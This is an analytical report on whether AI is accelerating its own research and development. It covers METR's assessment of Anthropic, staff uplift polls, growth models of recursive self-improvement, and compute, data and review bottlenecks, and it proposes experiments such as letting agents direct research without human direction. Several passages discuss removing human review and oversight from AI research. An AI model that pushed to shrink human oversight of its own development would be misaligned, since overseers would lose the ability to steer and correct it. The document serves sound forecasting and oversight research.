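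Even if AI really made each employee 12 times faster, the company's progress wouldn't speed up by the same amount. Suppose a research project takes ten days: five of human work and five of waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. If AI makes the human work ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half days, which is less than twice as fast.

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. This is a real benefit, but the extra experiments may all fail. METR treated the Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

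Cotra works backward, calculating how much faster researchers must be if AI has doubled the overall pace. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must provide all the extra speed. For example, if they used to provide half the progress, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

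Finding better algorithms takes labour and also computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the two matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate of the necessary uplift to perhaps 10x, while stressing that it could be substantially more or less.

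This is close to the 12x from the polls, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. The match is weak support, because both numbers are rough and the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling. The calculation also depends on how much computing power researchers had. If Anthropic tripled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, tripling labour would be enough, since √(3 × 3) = 3. An uplift of 10x would be far more than needed to explain the doubling.

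### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

METR's own research gives good reason to doubt self-reports. In a trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they tended to believe AI had helped them. Today's tools are far stronger, so the slowdown no longer applies, but people may still misjudge how AI affects their speed.

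*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR repeated its original trial from August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. The results moved towards a speed-up. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more; METR, 2026). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

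METR doesn't trust these later numbers, because developers increasingly refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the study probably understates the benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. And it couldn't reliably measure how long each task took when people ran several agents at once.

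In November, METR tried a design that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (gives it further training). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

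This is much better evidence than a Slack poll, and the gain is large for two models released about four months apart. But it is a pilot on one task with an obvious score, the kind of task agents do best. Since nobody worked without AI, it doesn't measure the total uplift, which the polls and Cotra's calculation estimate.

Anthropic staff have reported larger gains from AI with each model. *wunan's Shortform* cites the company's figures for heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, a median of 2x and a mean above 3x, but wunan doesn't believe them, partly because of METR's first trial. The reported gains rose from 2x to 4x to 12x. If staff overestimated by the same proportion each time, the real gains still rose, so the trend is more informative than any single figure. But the questions and the groups of people changed between these reports, and the last report came from an emoji poll.

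### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

METR calls this guess substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause, and Cotra says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and one of the researchers METR interviewed thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

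Progress sped up around October 2025, but Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's measured work as late as February 2026, which makes it hard to attribute the speedup to agents taking over the research. AI could have helped in smaller ways before then, but a new model takes months to affect its successors. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but claims that AI is now the main reason the pace has stayed high.

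In a rival explanation from nostalgebraist, AI need not have contributed much to the speed-up. The 2024 speed-up in ECI scores came from OpenAI's models, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company sped up once, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were too weak in 2024. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

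Data from other benchmarks fit the first half of this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress. On three, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Epoch AI adds that several things changed within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used when models answer, so even the 2024 speed-up has no single established cause.

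The most damaging part of nostalgebraist's argument is that OpenAI's faster trend continued after 2024 as a roughly straight line. A new training method can therefore raise the pace for a long time, so Anthropic's high pace in late 2026 doesn't by itself show that AI is sustaining it. METR may have evidence that distinguishes between the two explanations, such as its estimates of algorithmic progress, but readers can't see it.

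Industry-wide figures have a related weakness, because they can accelerate even if no company's own figures do. In Todd's example, OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of total revenue rises towards tenfold as Anthropic's share grows. Similarly, the top ECI score rises faster when the lead passes to a company whose models were already improving faster.

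Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that much of the change comes from the computing power used for experiments. This is separate from the compute used to train the models, which METR ruled out as a cause. If AI lets researchers produce several times as many ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy the chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute.

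The result depends on how easily Anthropic can get more computing power. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli assumes each extra unit costs the same and admits that this is probably false. If the price rises steeply, the company adds less compute and AI accounts for more of the acceleration. AI's share would reach 80% only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Tadepalli inferred the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, not from Anthropic's accounts.

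Part of this dispute is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them worth buying, METR could reasonably credit AI with both the extra labour and the extra compute. The distinction between labour and compute still matters, because the same AI would speed up a company much less if it couldn't get more chips.

Public records of discoveries provide a check that doesn't depend on any company's benchmarks. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Their study predates OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results in October. Discoveries are harder to inflate than test scores, but their rate doesn't directly show whether AI is speeding up its own development. If mathematicians and their agents suddenly prove ten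 times as many theorems, AI has become very good at proving theorems, but human research and more chips alone could have produced that improvement. A more direct test would need similar records of improvements in AI training. Companies keep most of those improvements secret, and Anthropic's redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress.

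## Would faster AI research keep accelerating or hit limits?

Recursive self-improvement requires each gain to make the next one come sooner. A company whose models improve twice as fast as before may have had only a one-time speedup. In the standard model used by economists who study innovation, whether gains keep speeding up later ones depends mainly on one ratio, which nobody has measured well.

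### The growth model

Let S be the efficiency of AI software. If S doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Research raises S at this rate:

dS/dt = E^λ · S^(1−β)

E is research effort, including people, agents and the computing power they use. λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles progress, while a lower value means researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, the same effort always raises S by the same percentage. At β = 1, each doubling of S halves the percentage gain from the same effort.

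Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, E^λ · S^(−β). While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire staff and buy chips. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S lets those chips do twice as much research. E is then proportional to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

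The table shows two invented cases with β = 1, in which the first doubling of S takes 12 months.

| | λ = 1.2 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.8 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the growth rate with each doubling of S | about +15% | about −13% |
| Time for the second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 42 months |

Taken literally, the equation in the first case gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, so something outside the equation would have to stop them. In the second case, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore don't treat full automation as proof of what they call "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

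### Ideas get harder to find

In most fields, β is well above zero, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), they found that research effort rose while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that fields from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

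Even if ideas in AI get harder to find as quickly as they do in crop research, AI could be different because a better model, unlike a better strain of wheat, can do research in its own field. Progress can also accelerate while each improvement takes more work. If the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last, but three times as many agents can usefully share that work, the improvement takes less time. *From Grind to Grasp* cites the history of writing, printing and digital networks, which shows that people can gain a lot by sharing results instead of repeating one another's work.

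### What is r for AI?

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a period of steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year, which gives r = 1, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down.

Other estimates of software progress lead to very different answers. The table uses estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected from several research teams, and again assumes that effort triples each year.

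| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | What it covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5x | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.8 |
| 3x | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5x | All of training | 1.1 |
| 10x | All of training | 2.1 |

These figures differ so much partly because nobody observes software efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from the improvement in models that growth in training compute doesn't explain, and the compute figures for models since 2024 are uncertain.

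The growth of research effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, but not all of those people do research. If effort only doubled each year, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an r of 1.6. But effort may have grown much faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. We can't calculate how much this added to total effort without knowing how much of the company's research spending it represents.

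The method also assumes steady growth, so it becomes unreliable if progress starts to accelerate.

### How much does a better model help build the next one?

The simple model assumes that research effort doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues instead consider separately how much a gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and how much a higher score raises research effort.

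They estimate from the historical relationship between computing power and ECI scores that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r = 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those points roughly double research effort, or about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research at least 15% more productive.

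The second step is much harder to measure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't established that AI sped up engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in their own output. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself.

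Even 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their labour is only part of the research effort. The staff were also describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

But the average gain per point can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had each added 3% and the last eight 15%, the total gain would also have been close to fourfold, and the latest models would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

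The threshold also depends on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough. The calculation therefore helps show what to measure, but it can't establish whether AI is above the threshold.

Two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), say much the same in a METR note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They describe the paper's estimates as "very loose" and a first draft. They list many reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and of computing power for training, experiments or running agents. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

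### Amdahl's law and the queue for code review

However fast agents get, they can't speed up the parts of research they don't do. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives the effect on the whole project. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold makes the work overall about 5.3 times faster, or 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09). Doing that 90% instantly would make it only 10 times faster, because the other 10% would take as long as before.

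Anthropic has run into this with code review. Suppose an engineer takes nine hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it. If Claude writes the change in 54 minutes, review goes from a tenth of the total time to more than half. Anthropic describes a similar problem outside engineering, where staff working with Claude come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

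Amdahl's law still allows very large speed-ups. Anthropic suggests that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5%, and people did only that part, research could in principle go up to 20 times as fast, far above the roughly twofold pace that METR estimated. The law rules out unlimited acceleration while people do part of the work, but it gives little reason to expect the present acceleration to stop soon.

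Companies can also reduce the amount of human review, as Anthropic has begun to do with its automated code reviewer. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people "by all means". A company can always get through a backlog faster by checking less, so review will limit the pace of research only as long as the company insists on it.

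AI may also help with only some parts of training, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two stages that cost $5 million each, and agents make one of them almost free. The total cost falls quickly from $10 million towards $5 million and then stops falling until agents learn to improve the other stage. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, low-level code that runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

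### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Researchers usually can't tell whether a training method works until they train a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Anthropic writes that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly. It offers this as a reason to think AI can automate research, but if the claim is right, a shortage of chips would probably slow progress.

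Agents also run on chips, so if the stock of chips is fixed, running more agents leaves less computing power for the experiments they propose. A chart that Willison reproduces shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI roughly quadrupling between June and late August 2026.

How much this matters depends on how easily research labour, human or AI, can replace experiment compute. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. The table shows how research output changes if labour grows 100-fold while compute stays the same, assuming the two start out equally important.

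| How far labour can replace compute | Research output |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1x |
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | About 2x, and never more |
| Moderately (elasticity 1, as in Cotra's model) | 10x |
| Completely | About 50x |

In the first two cases, a shortage of chips would soon hold up even a large number of brilliant agents. Even in the third, a fixed supply of experiment compute makes acceleration much harder to sustain. Doubling software efficiency would double the AI labour but raise total research effort by a factor of only √2, so r would have to exceed 2, rather than 1, for progress to keep accelerating.

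The main reply is that better researchers waste less compute. They catch bugs before a run starts, skip experiments that wouldn't change anyone's mind, and find ways to answer the same question with less compute. If half of a company's experiments are useless, replacing them with useful ones would double what it learns from the same chips. Better software may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a test that needed 1,000 chips now needs 500, the company can run twice as many tests on the same chips.

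That last argument works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, as happened when Anthropic tried one of its agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4. If experiments have to grow along with the best models, the savings disappear.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They fitted two versions of an economic model to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and the two versions gave conflicting results. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether larger training runs require more compute for experiments. The data also end before agents could do much research.

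There is better evidence that past software progress depended on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others showing that better algorithms have mostly helped large models. In an extreme version of this relationship, a model's ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both start at 10, ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 has no effect until training compute also increases. Doubling T to 20 then raises ability to 400.

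This may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Computing power was growing several-fold a year, so they had good reason to develop methods for very large runs. If chips became scarce, people or agents might find methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. The historical data can't show how well that would work, because the leading companies haven't had to try.

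METR tested whether spending more on agents keeps producing improvements. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Based on interviews with contributors, human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then struggle with the harder ones.

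This is good evidence that running the same agent for longer is a poor substitute for a better researcher, though the agents' curve came from a single run. It is less informative about recursive self-improvement, in which each new model is supposed to be better than the last. If each new model can find improvements that the last one couldn't, progress can continue even though each model's gains level off.

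### Would AI run out of data?

Some apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of it does. Companies have learned to filter the text they use for pretraining and have spent heavily on examples and practice problems for post-training. If AI's gains came largely from better data, agents that only write better training code won't reproduce them.

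Filtering bad text out of pretraining data may give a large improvement once, but little bad text is then left to remove. Post-training data looks easier to expand, since agents can write practice problems for models, as the model in the Absolute Zero experiment did, and build the environments in which models practise.

Researchers have another reason to doubt that data will be the limit. In a 2024 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data. If that continues, a fixed supply of text will support better models each year. There are almost no public estimates of what companies spend on data, so it is hard to judge how much they depend on buying more.

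Data probably won't limit every ability equally. Agents can produce endless mathematics and programming problems because a program can check the answers. They can't produce data this way about facts that take time to emerge. Anthropic gives the example of a drug's effects over decades of use, which no amount of intelligence can reveal in advance.

AI could get much better at AI research while improving slowly at other things. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In their model, the acceleration can continue even if AI improves only at the skills that help build the next AI system. An AI system could become excellent at optimising training code while remaining mediocre at medicine. However, a discovery made along the way, such as a method for learning from far fewer examples, could quickly spread the gains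 to other fields.

### "Lossy self-improvement"

Lambert combines several of these limits into one argument in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026). He writes that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which each model brings bigger improvements than the last and the process loses no efficiency. He agrees that models are becoming central to their own development, but he expects friction to prevent these conditions from being met and progress to look more linear than exponential.

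Lambert's first source of friction is that agents optimise too narrowly. They can lower a model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, but that doesn't guarantee people will find the model more useful. The best researchers have to improve many measures at once. In post-training, Lambert says, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He recalls the excitement during his PhD about AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design, and says it never changed his job.

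The second is that extra agents add less and less. Copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas, and someone has to give them work. Lambert thinks a researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but that few people could think of 300 to 400 useful tasks a day. The third is competition for resources inside a company, where managers decide which projects get computing power. He thinks this would slow research only slightly on its own, but that it makes it unlikely anyone would give agents billions of dollars of computing power for an entirely isolated research programme.

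The evidence since March is mixed. Agents can now delegate to other agents, so nobody has to write 400 tasks by hand. This addresses the problem of assigning work, but not the problem of repetition. In the weak-to-strong experiment, vague human hints were enough to vary the agents' ideas, so a small amount of human direction can reduce repetition, though it also keeps people involved.

The results on narrow optimisation support Lambert more clearly. Agents do best on problems with a single score, and they failed badly when Kirgis and colleagues gave them open-ended research questions. The strongest evidence against him is that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on an index that combines many benchmarks, which would be hard to explain if agents were improving one measure at the expense of the rest. But most of those benchmarks have clear answers, so the index may miss the damage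 he worries about.

Friction alone also doesn't determine whether AI research keeps accelerating, because Burtsev's formula allows a loop to lose part of every gain and still grow. Lambert gives good reasons to think much of the gain is lost, but his conclusion depends on how much, which he doesn't estimate. One reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction was fixed or "just today's bottleneck", and code review suggests that at least some of it can change.

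Even if Lambert is right that progress will look like a straight line on an ECI chart, AI could still change extremely quickly. ECI scores rise by roughly the same number of points each time effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) doubles, so a straight line means exponential growth in effective compute.

### No clear bottleneck for the coming year

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz reports that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

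The finding deserves some weight, but readers can't check whether METR examined experiment compute, data and human review separately, or how close it thought each was to becoming a bottleneck. A bottleneck can also go unnoticed until the rest of the work speeds up. For example, an hour of review would hardly have mattered before Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code.

METR's finding is compatible with the calculation that put AI below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because that calculation holds staff and chips fixed, while Anthropic keeps adding both. Better AI also brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, and those chips help produce better AI. A company can accelerate this way for some time even if its software research alone couldn't sustain the acceleration.

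To sustain a faster pace, though, AI has to keep adding to research effort. Suppose r = 1, and a company's research effort and software efficiency both triple each year. To double the pace permanently, efficiency has to grow ninefold a year, so effort has to grow ninefold too. If hiring and new chips still provide a threefold increase, better AI has to provide another threefold increase every year. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic, where the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at its new rate. If AI made every researcher ten times as fast and then stopped improving, the company would get a burst of discoveries, then gradually fall back to its old pace.

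The supply of chips can't grow this quickly forever either. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, much faster than the economy that pays for it. Local opposition is already hindering construction, with at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. If chip growth slows while r is still below 1, AI progress will slow, even if agents are doing all the research by then.

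## What observations would settle the disagreement?

Most of the evidence so far fits both sides. Agents that lead 26% of a company's research work could lead nearly all of it by the end of 2027, or they could stall at the tasks that need judgment. The table describes six tests for which the two sides expect different results. Four are about who directs the research, and two are about whether AI is speeding it up. Most of the predictions are inferences from each side's arguments, not published forecasts.

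| Test | If RSI is near, expect | If it is distant, expect | Who could run it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders rate how much of a company's research AI does | By the end of 2027, much of the work at AL5, including some choices of what to work on | AL5 only in routine work, such as watching training runs | METR, at Anthropic |
| The newest agents tackle the questions of 50 unpublished papers | About as many acceptances as human papers get | Few or none | Any well-funded research group |
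| Agents and researchers each choose questions, and judges compare the results blind | Judges prefer the agents' questions about half the time | Judges mostly prefer the researchers' questions | Any well-funded research group |
| A company removes human direction from part of a research programme | That part keeps up for months | That part falls behind once the existing plans run out | An AI company |
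| Each model designs its successor's training method, with equal computing power every time | The gain grows from one generation to the next | The gain shrinks | Outsiders on a small scale, companies at the frontier |
| Evaluators adjust the pace of progress for chips, staff and benchmark tuning | The adjusted pace keeps rising | The adjusted pace levels off or falls back | Companies, or evaluators who can see their records |

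Some people should expect mixed evidence. Anthropic, for example, thinks gains will probably compound while people keep directing the research, so it should expect the doubters to be right about who sets the direction but wrong about how fast AI improves.

### Autonomous work, rated by outsiders

Anthropic's index contained no AL5 work in August, so any would be new. Some may appear soon, because Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. But an agent that restarts crashed runs without being asked would count as AL5, and a sceptic could accept that agents do this without changing their mind.

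The tasks in Epoch's "decide" phase are the informative ones. If agents allocated computing power between projects and managers stopped reviewing the choices, it would be hard to argue that people still set the direction. If AL5 were still confined to routine work at the end of 2027, Todd's projection of near-full automation would have been wrong.

Outsiders should do the rating because Claude currently rates its own work. With a random sample of 300 tasks, they could estimate a share of 26% to within about five percentage points. Comparing their ratings with Claude's on the same tasks would then show how far to trust Claude's ratings of the thousands of others. The raters should also interview the people involved, since written records are incomplete.

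### More papers, and questions that agents choose

The shadow evaluations covered only two papers, so the rejections alone are weak evidence. NeurIPS has accepted roughly a quarter of submissions in recent years, so two average human papers would both be rejected about 56% of the time. The agents' very low scores were more informative than the rejections.

Fifty papers would cost about $150,000 in model use at the original budget of $3,000 each, plus chips and reviewers' time. For comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement. Finding 50 teams willing to share unpublished work would be harder. If reviewers accepted none of the 50 papers, the agents' true acceptance rate would probably be below 6%.

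The reviewers should read the agents' papers mixed with human ones, without knowing which are which. If the agents' papers were accepted as often as the human ones, few people could still claim that agents can't do open-ended research. If the newest models failed in the same ways as Claude Opus 4.8 despite much higher benchmark scores, that would be evidence against the idea that judgment improves along with other abilities.

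Agents could pass this test and still be bad at choosing problems, because each question comes from a human team. To test how well agents choose, researchers and agents could each propose 100 questions in the same field. The same agents would then investigate all 200 on equal budgets, so that differences in skill at answering questions don't affect the comparison. Judges would compare the results in pairs without knowing who proposed each question. They should see the results before judging, because a proposal can sound exciting and produce nothing useful.

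With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. If the judges preferred the agents' questions half the time, the doubters would lose one of their main arguments. If the judges preferred the agents' questions only a quarter of the time, agents would still need people to choose the problems. October's experiment with agents' own questions couldn't distinguish between these results because it included no human questions for comparison. Even a well-run comparison would miss questions whose importance becomes clear only years later.

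### Removing the researchers

A company could split its work on making training cheaper into two halves and give both the same model, chips and overall goal. Researchers would direct one half as usual. In the other, agents would choose every problem and experiment, though people could still stop them. After six months, the company would measure which savings also appear in full-size training runs.

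If the directed half cut costs by 30% and the undirected half by 27%, human direction would be adding very little, which would count against the view that research judgment is the bottleneck. If the undirected half cut costs by only 10%, full automation wouldn't be near, however much code the agents had written. A third group, in which a researcher gives directions for an hour a week, would test Anthropic's claim that each person could steer far more work.

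The trial has to outlast the company's existing plans. Otherwise the agents can spend six months working through good ideas that people listed before the trial began. The halves also need separate code, or the agents will pick up the researchers' discoveries. The result of a single comparison could be due to luck, so the company should divide many small projects at random.

Only a company has the chips, staff and unsolved problems for this experiment, and it may not be free to run a large version. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for AI safety legislation in an essay in early December. White (2026) writes that one of them is "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement" that keeps humans in the loop, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter from the company to British MPs. Depending on its wording, such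 a law could forbid this experiment.

### Does each generation improve the next one by more?

To test whether gains compound, researchers could give a model a fixed amount of computing power to design a training method, use the method to train a successor, and then give the successor the same job. The fixed amount has to include the computing power the model uses to think. Gains of 10, 12 and 14.4 points would be compounding, since each is 1.2 times the last, while gains of 10, 8 and 6.4 would be shrinking toward zero.

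Shrinking gains could mean that the later models are no better at research, or that the easy improvements have run out. To tell these apart, researchers also need to run a swap test for each generation, in which the old and new models start from the same training method with the same budget. The gains compound only if the newer model's advantage grows from one swap test to the next. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also want a comparison with a simpler use of the same resources. If the original model does equally well when given more attempts, the recursion has added nothing.

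Noise is a serious problem because an error of three points in each measured gain would make it impossible to tell a gain of 10 points from one of 12. Averaging nine complete reruns would reduce the error to about one point, but that would require training nine frontier models, which no company will do just to check a measurement.

A small model would be cheaper to train but couldn't do the research. Outsiders could instead start with a capable open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and let each generation redesign only the post-training. This would leave out pretraining, but if the gains and the swap-test advantage grew over four or five generations, the claim that gains from such loops always die out would be wrong. Shrinking gains would count against acceleration from software alone, though not against acceleration at a company that keeps buying chips.

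### The pace after adjusting for other causes

If Anthropic's models keep improving quickly through 2027, people will still disagree about why unless someone adjusts for growth in staff and compute. Suppose the company makes discoveries twice as fast as before, but has 1.5 times the staff and 2.7 times the experiment compute expected from its earlier trends. In Cotra's simple model, the speedup from the extra staff and compute would be √(1.5 × 2.7), or about 2, so they could explain the whole increase.

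Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share uses a guess about research compute, which the real figures would replace. Tadepalli argues that if such compute plays a large role, that favours regulations restricting it, so the size of the role matters for policy as well as for forecasts.

To control for benchmark tuning, outsiders could write new tasks after the models finish training, keep them private and give them to every company's models. If Anthropic's models improve just as quickly on these tasks, tuning doesn't explain their improvement.

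An adjusted pace of three times the old one would be very hard to explain as a one-off benefit from a new training method. If the adjusted pace fell back close to the old one, AI would have contributed much less than METR thinks. A pace that stayed at twice the old one would settle little, because either a new training method or growing help from AI could sustain it.

METR could already do much of this for Anthropic because, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the data it received included training compute in each domain. But the pattern may be different at OpenAI or Google.

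### Figures that don't settle it

The share of code that AI writes is now almost uninformative, because it was already above 80% at Anthropic in May and both sides expect it to approach 100%. Counting code across the industry doesn't help either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved code changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub, but most of those commits presumably have nothing to do with building AI.

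Total agent hours can fall even when agents improve. If a better agent does in one hour what the last one did in three, the same work takes two-thirds fewer hours.

Company revenue is a popular indicator. Todd calculated in spring that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue matters because it pays for chips, but customers will pay for an excellent coding assistant whether or not it can choose a research question. Spending on agents has the same weakness and also changes with prices.

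METR (2026) found flaws in Anthropic's staff survey when it reviewed the February risk report. Companies could fix those flaws, but even a perfect survey of how much faster people feel they work would measure their own work, not the company's progress.

### Who can see the evidence

Outsiders can test AI judgment using publicly available models, but most of the other tests require a company's private records. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

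In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

These terms appear to let Anthropic redact less than it could in METR's eleven-week assessment, where it could redact any non-public information. The next assessment will show whether more evidence gets published under the new terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, but they get less access and more limited rights to publish.

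In November, OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay of a few months could matter more here than in most industries, because the company may have replaced the model by then.

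Access to records isn't enough for the generation test or the undirected trial, which can't be done by reading documents. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest here, since it is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

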